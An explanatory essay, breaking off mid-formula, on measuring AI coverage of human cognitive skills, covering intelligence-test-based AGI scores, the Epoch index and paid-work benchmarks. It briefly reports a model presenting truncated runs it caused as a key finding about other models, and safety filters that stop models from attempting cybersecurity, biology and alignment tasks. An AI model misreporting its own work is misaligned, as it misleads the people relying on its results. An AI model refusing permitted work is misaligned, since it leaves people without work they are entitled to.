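# How much of human cognitive skill AI could cover, and what that would mean for specialist scientists

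## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match or beat experts at some kinds of intellectual work and do badly at others. People were asking whether AI could come to do nearly all intellectual work, and what would then happen to those who do it for a living, before these systems existed. Stephen Hawking raised a version of this question on 29 April 1980 in "Is the End in Sight for Theoretical Physics?", his inaugural lecture as Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge.

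Hawking spent most of the lecture on a different sort of ending. He thought that physicists might have a complete, unified theory of nature's forces by the end of the century. He turned to machines only in the last few lines, where he said that computers were a useful aid but human minds had to direct them. If computers kept developing at their recent rate, though, it seemed "quite possible that they will take over altogether in theoretical physics". He ended the text reprinted in *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays* (1994) by suggesting that maybe "the end is in sight for theoretical physicists, if not for theoretical physics".

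The unified theory did not arrive on time. By 1988, according to the biography *Stephen Hawking* (White, 2002), Hawking was writing about "if" physicists find it rather than "when". The remark about computers had no date attached, and physicists are discussing it again. In a June 2026 talk at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Physics*, Brown (2026) speculated about what will become of the field if language models keep improving as they have over the past five years.

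### What the machines are now

The computers of 1980 followed rules that a programmer had written. Most of the systems at issue today are large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, which a developer tunes until the function is good at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. The developer then trains it further, rewarding answers that people prefer or that an automatic check marks as correct. To answer a question, the finished model produces text one fragment at a time, each depending on everything that came before. Any ability it has in physics comes from this training rather than from rules of physics that a programmer wrote into it.

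An *agent* is an AI model with tools, set up to take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Developers build it by placing the model inside an ordinary program, often called a harness, that gives it instructions and a list of tools, such as a search engine or a way to run code. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The program repeats this until the model produces a final answer. Hawking noted in 1980 that a human mind has to do the directing, but that limit now applies much more to the goal than to the individual steps.

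This makes ability slightly awkward to measure. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out that the same model will score differently depending on the harness around it, much as a person may score higher on an arithmetic test with a calculator. They still favour testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and that is what people will use.

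### Moravec's flooded landscape

People still use an image of machine progress from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) imagined a "landscape of human competence" in which height represents how hard a skill is for computers. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the mountain peaks. Slowly rising water represents computer performance. It began to flood the lowlands around 1950, replacing human calculators and record clerks, and had reached the foothills by the late 1990s; IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec thought that at that rate the peaks would be under water within another half century.

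Moravec based the forecast on an estimate that a computer needs about 1 billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion as well as the human retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he calculated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions per second. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

Much of this holds up. The heights do not follow human ideas of difficulty (an observation known as Moravec's paradox), and the rough order was right for chess and physical skill. *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a digest of a yearly survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that the best models of early 2026 were at or above human level on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, while robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks such as folding clothes. At least half of social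 interaction looks misplaced, because machines could handle ordinary written conversation well before housework, though Burnell and colleagues count social cognition among the areas that still lack good tests.

Some evidence also suggests that the flood is slow, at least for office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. A task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, and newer models improved by roughly the same amount on short and long tasks. If progress came in crashing waves, success would fall steeply as tasks got longer, and each new model would abruptly bring a further band of tasks within reach. However, the study excluded tasks where a language model seemed unlikely to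 cut the time needed by at least 10%, so it covers only tasks that AI could already do or nearly do.

Moravec pictured AI's progress as a sea with a single level because, he argued, computers are universal machines whose potential "extends uniformly over a boundless expanse of tasks". That may be true of what computers could do in principle, but it does not follow that the programs people manage to build will improve uniformly, and they haven't. The same survey that reports models matching people on PhD-level science questions lists telling the time among their weak points. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes this unevenness to progress concentrating where training data and ways of scoring the results are plentiful, and stalling where they are scarce. If that is right, computing power cannot be the only thing that sets the level, and separate basins filling at different speeds would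 be a better picture than a sea.

### Three questions that look like one

Moravec's picture also shows people leaving as soon as the water arrives. That is a fair description of the human calculators, whose job was almost entirely arithmetic. Once a machine could do the sums, it could do the job, and once it could do the job cheaply, employers stopped paying people to do it. In most expert work, one step doesn't guarantee the next, so it helps to ask separately whether AI can perform a skill, whether it can do a whole job that uses that skill, and whether employers will stop paying people to do that job.

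In theoretical physics in late 2026, the answer differs for skill, for the whole job and for pay. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. So for well-defined calculations, the answer to the question about skill is yes. No comparable score exists for the whole job, and Raju doubts there can be one. Physicists can go on giving models open research questions, he told Kagan-Kans, "but that's not an evaluation", because nobody holds the answers. As for pay, the physicists in the article are still employed, and many are producing papers faster than before, though that could change.

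Employers may keep people in a job even when a machine could do all of it. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, gives the example of Nissan, which used industrial robots heavily in its Japanese car plants and far more sparingly in India. The same technology was available in both countries, but Indian wages were about a tenth of Japanese ones, so people were cheaper. AI answers cost $3 apiece, so physicists have less protection from cost than Indian car workers had, but employers may have other reasons to keep a person in the job, such as needing somebody to take responsibility for the result.

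*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap across fields. AI has passed expert baselines on a growing set of bounded, well-specified tasks. In experiments, the useful human contribution is moving towards specifying and verifying the work, but this shift is barely visible in labour-market data.

### Skills, tasks and jobs

The other terms build on Autor's distinction between skills and tasks. A *skill* is a capability that a worker has and applies to tasks. A *task* is a unit of work with an identifiable result, such as a finished calculation or a referee's report. A *job* is a bundle of tasks. O*NET OnLine, the public version of the Department of Labor's catalogue, lists eleven tasks for physicists. They include performing complex calculations and developing theories, but also teaching students, writing funding proposals, reviewing other people's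 papers and helping to design equipment. A system that did every calculation perfectly would cover one of the eleven tasks, or perhaps two or three if it also did data analysis and simulation.

*Coverage* is the share of human cognitive skills at which AI performs at least as well as a stated human standard. The *human standard* is the person whose performance AI is compared with, and a coverage figure means little without it. Mertens and colleagues show how much depends on this choice. Their graders judged the same AI responses against three standards and found 60% good enough to use without edits, 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% better than an average worker's.

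Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. They would place each system within that sample's range on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. This suits questions about general ability but is of very little use for comparing AI with specialists. According to O*NET, the United States has 24,600 employed physicists, around one adult in ten thousand, so a representative sample of a thousand Americans would most likely contain none. A system could outscore everybody in such a sample and still be a poor physicist. Forecasters who predict full coverage often treat "as good as people" as if it meant "as good as the people who do this for a living".

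*Displacement* is a fall in the paid human work done in an occupation because machines do its tasks. *Augmentation* means that AI increases what a worker produces while the worker is still needed. On the grading scale in the study by Mertens and colleagues, output counts as augmentation if it is useful but needs a person's edits, and as potential automation if a manager would accept it as delivered.

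Augmentation isn't always safe for workers. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, warn against using "augmenting" as a catch-all for technology that works alongside people. A better drill makes a worker faster at drilling, but if customers want hardly any more holes than before, the job takes fewer hours and wages can fall, even though the worker still does the drilling. In their model, the technology that reliably raises wages is the kind that creates new tasks for people. Moravec's landscape can't represent new tasks because its terrain is fixed.

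A *checkable problem* is one whose proposed answer a person or a machine can easily and reliably confirm or reject. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to a given large number is hard, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Developers can train a model on checkable problems automatically, because every attempt can be marked reliably, and users can trust the answers without redoing the work. Many expert problems are harder to check than they look. Raju's team had a written solution for each of its fifty calculations, and on the first marking GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 90%. When the researchers showed the model the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it pointed out subtle errors in several of them, and the mistakes did turn out to be the humans'.

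### The stages of research

A physicist's eleven tasks have no particular order, but a piece of research usually follows a sequence. Scientists choose a question, turn it into a tractable problem (one definite enough to work on with the available methods), calculate or run an experiment, check and interpret the result, and then persuade others. The theory that Hawking favoured in 1980 shows how much can depend on each step.

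Hawking chose to ask whether a single theory could describe gravity together with the other forces, which is far too vague a question to calculate with. Earlier attempts to bring gravity into quantum theory had given infinite quantities where there should have been finite ones. He therefore narrowed the question to something close to a yes-or-no problem, whether the infinities in one candidate theory, N = 8 supergravity, all cancel. By his account, if any of them fail to cancel, infinitely many do, and the theory loses its power to predict.

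Then the work stalled. White recounts that in the early 1980s physicists estimated that the calculation would take four years, even with a computer, and thought it almost impossible to finish without a mistake. Nobody was willing to devote a career to it. The theory also contains only 28 force-carrying particles, too few to account for all those that physicists observe, so Hawking had to suppose that many familiar particles are composites of more basic ones. By the middle of the decade most enthusiasm had moved to string theory, partly because calculations with N = 8 were so difficult.

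A machine that could do and check four years of calculation in an afternoon would have removed the obstacle in the middle of this story. It is harder to say whether it would also have helped at the beginning, when Hawking bet on N = 8 for reasons such as that it works in four dimensions and includes gravity. Physicists often call the ability to make such bets well *taste*, or research judgement. Fast calculation does not supply taste directly, but it greatly reduces the time lost to a bad bet, since a theorist who can test a candidate in an afternoon has time to try fifty of them. Some of what physicists now call taste may turn out to be a way of coping with slow calculation.

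## Tests that compare AI with the range of human cognitive abilities

Estimating what share of human cognitive skills AI covers requires a list of those skills, which psychologists have spent more than a century compiling. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most major modern intelligence tests, came from factor analysis, in which researchers gave people many different mental tests, looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well, and treated each group as a sign of one underlying ability. The theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow ones such as memorising pairs of items at the bottom.

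### An AGI score built from intelligence tests

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned this tree into a marking scheme for AI. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive skill. They divide those skills into ten domains worth 10% each, adapt tasks from the test batteries that psychologists use on people, and add up the marks. There is no fixed exam. The paper describes each task with examples, and anyone can grade a system using the best tests available at the time, so two graders may reach different totals. These are the marks for two OpenAI models:

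| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, hidden rules, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
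| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently and without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but only 21 of the 60 for everything else. Of the 43 points it missed, ten were for storing memories and seven were for speed, where it was quick with text but slow with images, sound and a mouse pointer. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. One odd effect of this choice is that moving a pointer quickly is worth one point, half as much as all of calculus.

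The project page by Hendrycks and colleagues lists totals only for these two models, but benchmark results from 2026 suggest where newer models would score differently. GPT-5 lost three points on working out hidden rules, which is roughly what the ARC-AGI puzzles test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 99.9% on the latest version, ARC-AGI-3. The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that runs the model on the test. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, a blog post from a company that sells tools for building agents, gives 62.7% under the benchmark's standard interface. Both models in the table scored zero out of four for avoiding invented answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gives a false answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The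 rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which is a large improvement but still very unlikely to earn full marks.

GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, which it earned on school and early university material. GPT-6 Astra's 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, would earn the same ten points. Full credit for hidden rules and accurate recall would lift GPT-5's total only from 57% to 64%. Scores in other rows have probably risen too, but none of these results is evidence about long-term memory.

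### Two systems that both score 90%

Two AI systems can both score 90% on a test of ten equally weighted cognitive domains and still have very different abilities. One might have full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage, while the other has nine out of ten in every domain. In a six-month junior post in a physics group, the first would probably struggle more because it could not retain what it learned.

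A system that scores 90% but has no memory would do excellent work on its first day and be no better on its hundredth. It wouldn't remember which approximation failed in the second week, which sign convention the group uses, or what the supervisor corrected yesterday, so someone would have to explain the project again every day. Most supervisors would prefer a system that makes occasional mistakes at everything but knows the project by the third month. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the 90% case, compare the missing memory to amnesia, and recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

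Developers work around models' lack of long-term memory by feeding them a very long record of past work on each run or letting them search a store of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The objection to long records is partly about cost, which may fall. Using notes may also be a legitimate way to remember, since scientists keep notebooks for the same reason. The effect on employment depends on whether the system can learn the job with its notes, so a test that scores memory at zero because the model itself stores nothing would overlook a good workaround.

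### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's approach avoids this problem by scoring what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism. In 2023 the company presented Levels of AGI, a framework that defined stages on the way to general intelligence by how much of the human range a system outperforms. It required systems to be both highly capable and highly general, but did not specify how to measure either. The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 attempts to fill that gap.

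The taxonomy has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and suppressing a habitual response. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

Evaluators first run the system on many tasks for each of the ten faculties, using private questions that vary in format and difficulty and that an independent party has audited. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to the representative sample of adults. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty, with error margins. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample.

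Well under half of people are above the median on all ten faculties. The share would be only one in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated, but it is larger because human abilities tend to go together.

Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier schemes, including the AGI score, lack robust comparisons with human performance. A grader can indeed award AGI-score points for "rhythmic ability" without testing any people. Burnell and colleagues report speed separately from their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware. They also treat attention, learning and metacognition as separate faculties, while the AGI score folds some of these into other domains or omits them.

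The AGI score has a large practical advantage over DeepMind's framework because it has produced numbers, whereas the profiles in DeepMind's paper are of imaginary systems. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, they opened a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing. Half of the taxonomy therefore lacked good tests in March 2026, so any coverage figure given then mostly described the other half.

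### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from existing AI benchmarks, 41 of them as of mid-2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built the index because no single benchmark can measure progress for long. Within one to three years, the best systems tend to score so high that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI compares the difficulty of different benchmarks using models that have taken more than one of them.

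Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula at the core of the method:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones across all models and benchmarks together. If models that do well elsewhere fail on a benchmark, its D comes out high. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

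On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 140 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 88%. Going from 170 to 174 raises the expected score only from 98.2% to 99.2%, so the benchmark is almost useless for telling which of two models at that level is better, and comparing them requires harder benchmarks.

The top scores on the index have risen fast. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about 126. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, which is above the trend. The previous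 record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Astra's score was 166 in September, but it changed because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in.

On 4 November the group also changed its fitting procedure. The new method, described in Álvarez and Barry (2026), *Updating the Epoch Capabilities Index methodology to use a Bayesian model*, estimates a range of plausible capabilities for each model instead of one best value. Epoch AI can now estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another, such as a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

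*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identifies a weakness in how the new version treats perfect scores. On the curve above, no finite capability gives exactly 100%, so a statistician has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. On the invented benchmark, treating 100% as 99% would imply a capability of 173, and treating it as 99.9% would imply about 185. The other benchmarks reduce this effect, but it matters more as the best models get perfect scores on more tests.

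### Uneven ability in mathematics and software

Epoch AI also scores models separately on only the mathematics benchmarks (Math-ECI) or only the software engineering ones (SWE-ECI). It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the main index and re-estimates the model's capability from the smaller set. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Barry and Lee (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall in September, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher for software, at 167.

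This difference between developers has lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the software advantage in most generations of Anthropic's models, though the shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) likewise ranks the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first across eleven commercially valuable fields but calls it bad at software engineering.

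Still, the gaps are small. At 14 points a year, Astra's four-point advantage in mathematics amounts to about three and a half months of progress. The AGI score showed much larger gaps, with GPT-5 getting full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories. The two measures differ mainly because the ECI compares models with each other, not with people. If every model shares a weakness, the benchmark that tests it looks difficult, but no model looks weak. The domain scores also cannot show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software, because Epoch AI scales both to rise at the pace of the general index.

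The score of 174 does not correspond to any human standard either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### How far to trust the scores

The AGI score compares AI with a "well-educated adult", which is a low bar for science. One of its physics questions asks for the net force on a 2 kg object moving at constant velocity (the answer is zero), and GPT-4 already had full marks for science in 2023. Hendrycks and colleagues say they set out to measure human-level AI, chose to leave out specialised know-how, and do not offer the score as a predictor of automation. DeepMind's general sample has the same limit. Both schemes are therefore better at finding gaps than at certifying expertise. Physicists also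 need ordinary abilities such as memory, so a zero for memory is more informative about research work than ten out of ten for mathematics.

A human test may not measure the same thing in a machine. Asking a person to repeat a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order strains working memory, but a language model has the list in front of it throughout. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll groupings also describe how scores vary among people, and abilities may not group the same way in a system with a different design and training. Burnell and colleagues concede that some human faculties may be irrelevant to machines and that machines may have others that people lack. They propose testing each faculty with many tasks in different formats, so that a quirk of one task counts for less. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly treat a good score on any one dataset as necessary but not sufficient. Both approaches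 help, but the problem partly remains, particularly when a few short tests are used to predict how a system will behave over a long project.

Test questions may also have leaked into the training data, so a model could be recalling the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions or using similar new ones. Private tests are a stronger defence, and they are becoming more common. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index around such tests in October, according to EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026). Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, which limits cherry-picking by developers, but it accepts that they can still optimise for well-known tests. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively.

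However, secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find bad questions, which are common. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks and verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four. Leakage can only raise scores, so it cannot explain a zero, and it is unlikely to explain GPT-6 Astra's 49 out of 50 on unpublished physics calculations.

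## Trials of AI on paid professional work

In October 2025, GPT-5, which had an AGI score of 57%, attempted 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for paying clients. Only 1.7% of its results were good enough for a reasonable client to accept.

Part of the gap exists because test authors want questions that are short, contain everything needed to answer them and are easy to mark. Paid work is longer, needs more kinds of skill at once, and often has no answer key. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that many benchmarks compare new AI systems with older ones rather than with people.

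### The Remote Labor Index

The 240 projects make up the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a joint effort of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They removed categories that would not work as a standard test, including physical work, work whose results take time to show (such as improving a website's search ranking), and work that needs conversation with a client or a team. They then recruited 358 experienced freelancers, bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, and added a few dozen unusual projects, some from outside Upwork. After checking and filtering, 240 projects in 23 categories remained, including product models, architectural plans, animation, music and data analysis.

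Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished version. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on a project and charged an average of $633, and the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. The whole set cost $143,991. The team keeps 230 of the projects private so that developers cannot train on them.

An AI agent receives the brief and files and produces its own version of the work. Three human evaluators compare it with the professional's version, taking about 11 minutes each on average. Each rates the AI's version as unacceptable to a reasonable client, acceptable and as good as the professional's, or better than the professional's, and the majority view counts. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that get either of the top two ratings. Mazeika and colleagues chose an overall judgement because detailed checklists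 had worked badly, especially for design, where work could meet every listed requirement and still fall below professional standards.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when evaluators reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves. The evaluators also had an advantage over real clients because they could look at a finished professional version of the same job.

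Manus, the best of the first six agents, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six had cost $1,720 in total, which was 1.2% of the value of all the projects. Work was often rejected for basic faults. Across roughly 400 evaluations, 46% of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files and 15% were inconsistent, and some had several of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and others drew houses that changed appearance between views. The successes were mostly sound editing, logos and advertising images, written reports, data collection from websites, and interactive charts that required only code.

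### The rise to 16%

By July 2026 the best rate had risen more than sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Center first published 16.1% for Fable 5, but the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that this figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because US export controls had interrupted the test. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, well ahead of the other models. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current rate is probably higher.

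With 240 projects, chance alone makes a rate of 16% uncertain by about five percentage points either way. The gap between Fable 5 and the models of late 2025 is far too large to be due to chance. But the ranking among those older models means little, because one more successful project raises a model's rate by 0.4 points.

The agents also had more time and better tools in July. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July each agent had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics chip when the task needed one, and a second agent that reviewed its work. Longer time limits and more software probably don't explain most of the rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of such improvements.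 The reviewing agent's contribution is harder to estimate.

Better results also cost more. The Center allowed up to $150 of computing per project for Fable 5 and up to $50 for the other two models. The median professional charged $200. Roughly five in six of Fable 5's attempts failed, so each acceptable result would have cost about $950 if every project had used the full $150. Most projects cost less than the limit, and computing prices may fall, but a client would also have to pay someone to check which attempts had succeeded.

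The work that AI systems failed on in 2026 looks more professional than their failed work from 2025. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was much better than any earlier AI's, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was plain and misshapen. The Center published three examples of Fable 5's work and judged that a client would have rejected all of them.

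The index leans towards work that evaluators can look at or listen to, and it leaves out tutoring, project management and everything else that depends on dealing with people. It therefore does not measure the share of all remote work that AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI with a perfect score could still do worse than people at the excluded kinds of work.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

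Epoch AI, which produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, has run a smaller test on its own staff's work. It began in February 2026, when researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do several tasks from his job. The agents failed all of them, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

The group then extended the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart explain that, for the October 2026 edition, researchers gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help. Graders marked the output against the rubric, or list of requirements, that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. A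 score of 100% means the group could safely hand the task over to the model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The strongest models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst at work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. The newer models in Hong's November test, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short.

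This is a small test of one organisation's work, run by people with their own views on what good work there looks like. Its average score may also understate progress, because the researchers removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the researchers keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, the score could stay well below 100% even as less work is left for people.

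### Why 65% of a rubric can be worth very little

The rubric score counts how many requirements the work meets, but a client needs nearly all of them met at once. In HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), Udari Madhushani Sehwag, one of the researchers behind the RLI, gives the example of an attractive window design that nobody will pay for if the dimensions are wrong.

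One of the Epoch AI tasks went wrong in a similar way. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A report like that could earn marks for working code, accurate charts and clear prose even though its main conclusion was false.

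The requirements that a model meets may also be the easier ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. They therefore warn that 65% does not mean 65% of the way to automation, and say that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

Finding the mistakes also takes time. A reviewer who knows that a third of the requirements are unmet, but not which third, has to check everything. Checking a chart takes a minute, but checking a data analysis can take nearly as long as redoing it.

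The average share of requirements a model meets can be much higher than the share of tasks on which it meets them all. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, its average score would be 65%, but it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but a similar gap appears in practice. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from projects lasting several weeks, with the relevant facts scattered over thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria of any model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

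### Professional tests with much higher scores

AI does much better on some tests of professional work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues based its tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, and another is to write up an insurance investigation from two field reports. Experts compare the AI's version with a professional's and say which they prefer.

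In February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of these comparisons. The standard GPT-5.2, at its highest effort setting, reached 71%. On the RLI, the same model scored at most 2.5%, though at lower settings. Brand and Burnham compared the two tests with a third, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
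| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them, then made them harder for AI | Past freelance projects |
| Usual output | Text and office documents | A written answer | Video, sound, images, 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare AI and human work | An AI model applies a rubric | Experts compare AI and human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

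The kind of output probably affects these scores more than task length, which cannot explain them alone because the tasks that take people the least time have the middle score. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which language models do well, while an RLI project often requires the agent to use a graphics program and look critically at the result. The amount of clutter in the material supplied also matters. A GDPval task comes with only the necessary information, whereas APEX-Agents deliberately mixes in duplicate files and papers from unrelated projects.

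The choice of tasks can have an even larger effect. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, released GDPx on 1 November 2026 with 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. It chose fields where it thought the most expensive models would be worth paying for, and tried to make the test hard enough to distinguish between future models. Kan and colleagues report that the best score on release was 12%, and that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%. Safety filters lower the scores by sometimes stopping the leading models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), as does the default of giving no partial credit on law and finance tasks.

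GPT-6.2 Astra is a much stronger model than GPT-5.2, so its lower percentage on GDPx reflects a harder test. Because scores depend on a test's difficulty, they are most useful for comparing models on the same test over time. The 74% score does not measure the share of office work that AI can do, nor does the 19% score measure the share of frontier research and finance.

GDPval, APEX-Agents and the RLI also simplify work in the same way. The agent gets one complete set of instructions and hands in one result, with no chance to ask what the client meant or respond to comments. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even an AI with perfect scores would change jobs before it replaced them. People would spend less time producing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers have begun to do.

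### Errors over many steps

Sehwag's explanation for the low rates on the RLI is reliability: agents can do parts of a project but rarely get all the way through without a serious mistake. A simple calculation shows why this is hard. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, a project has n steps, the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the result, then

chance of success = pⁿ

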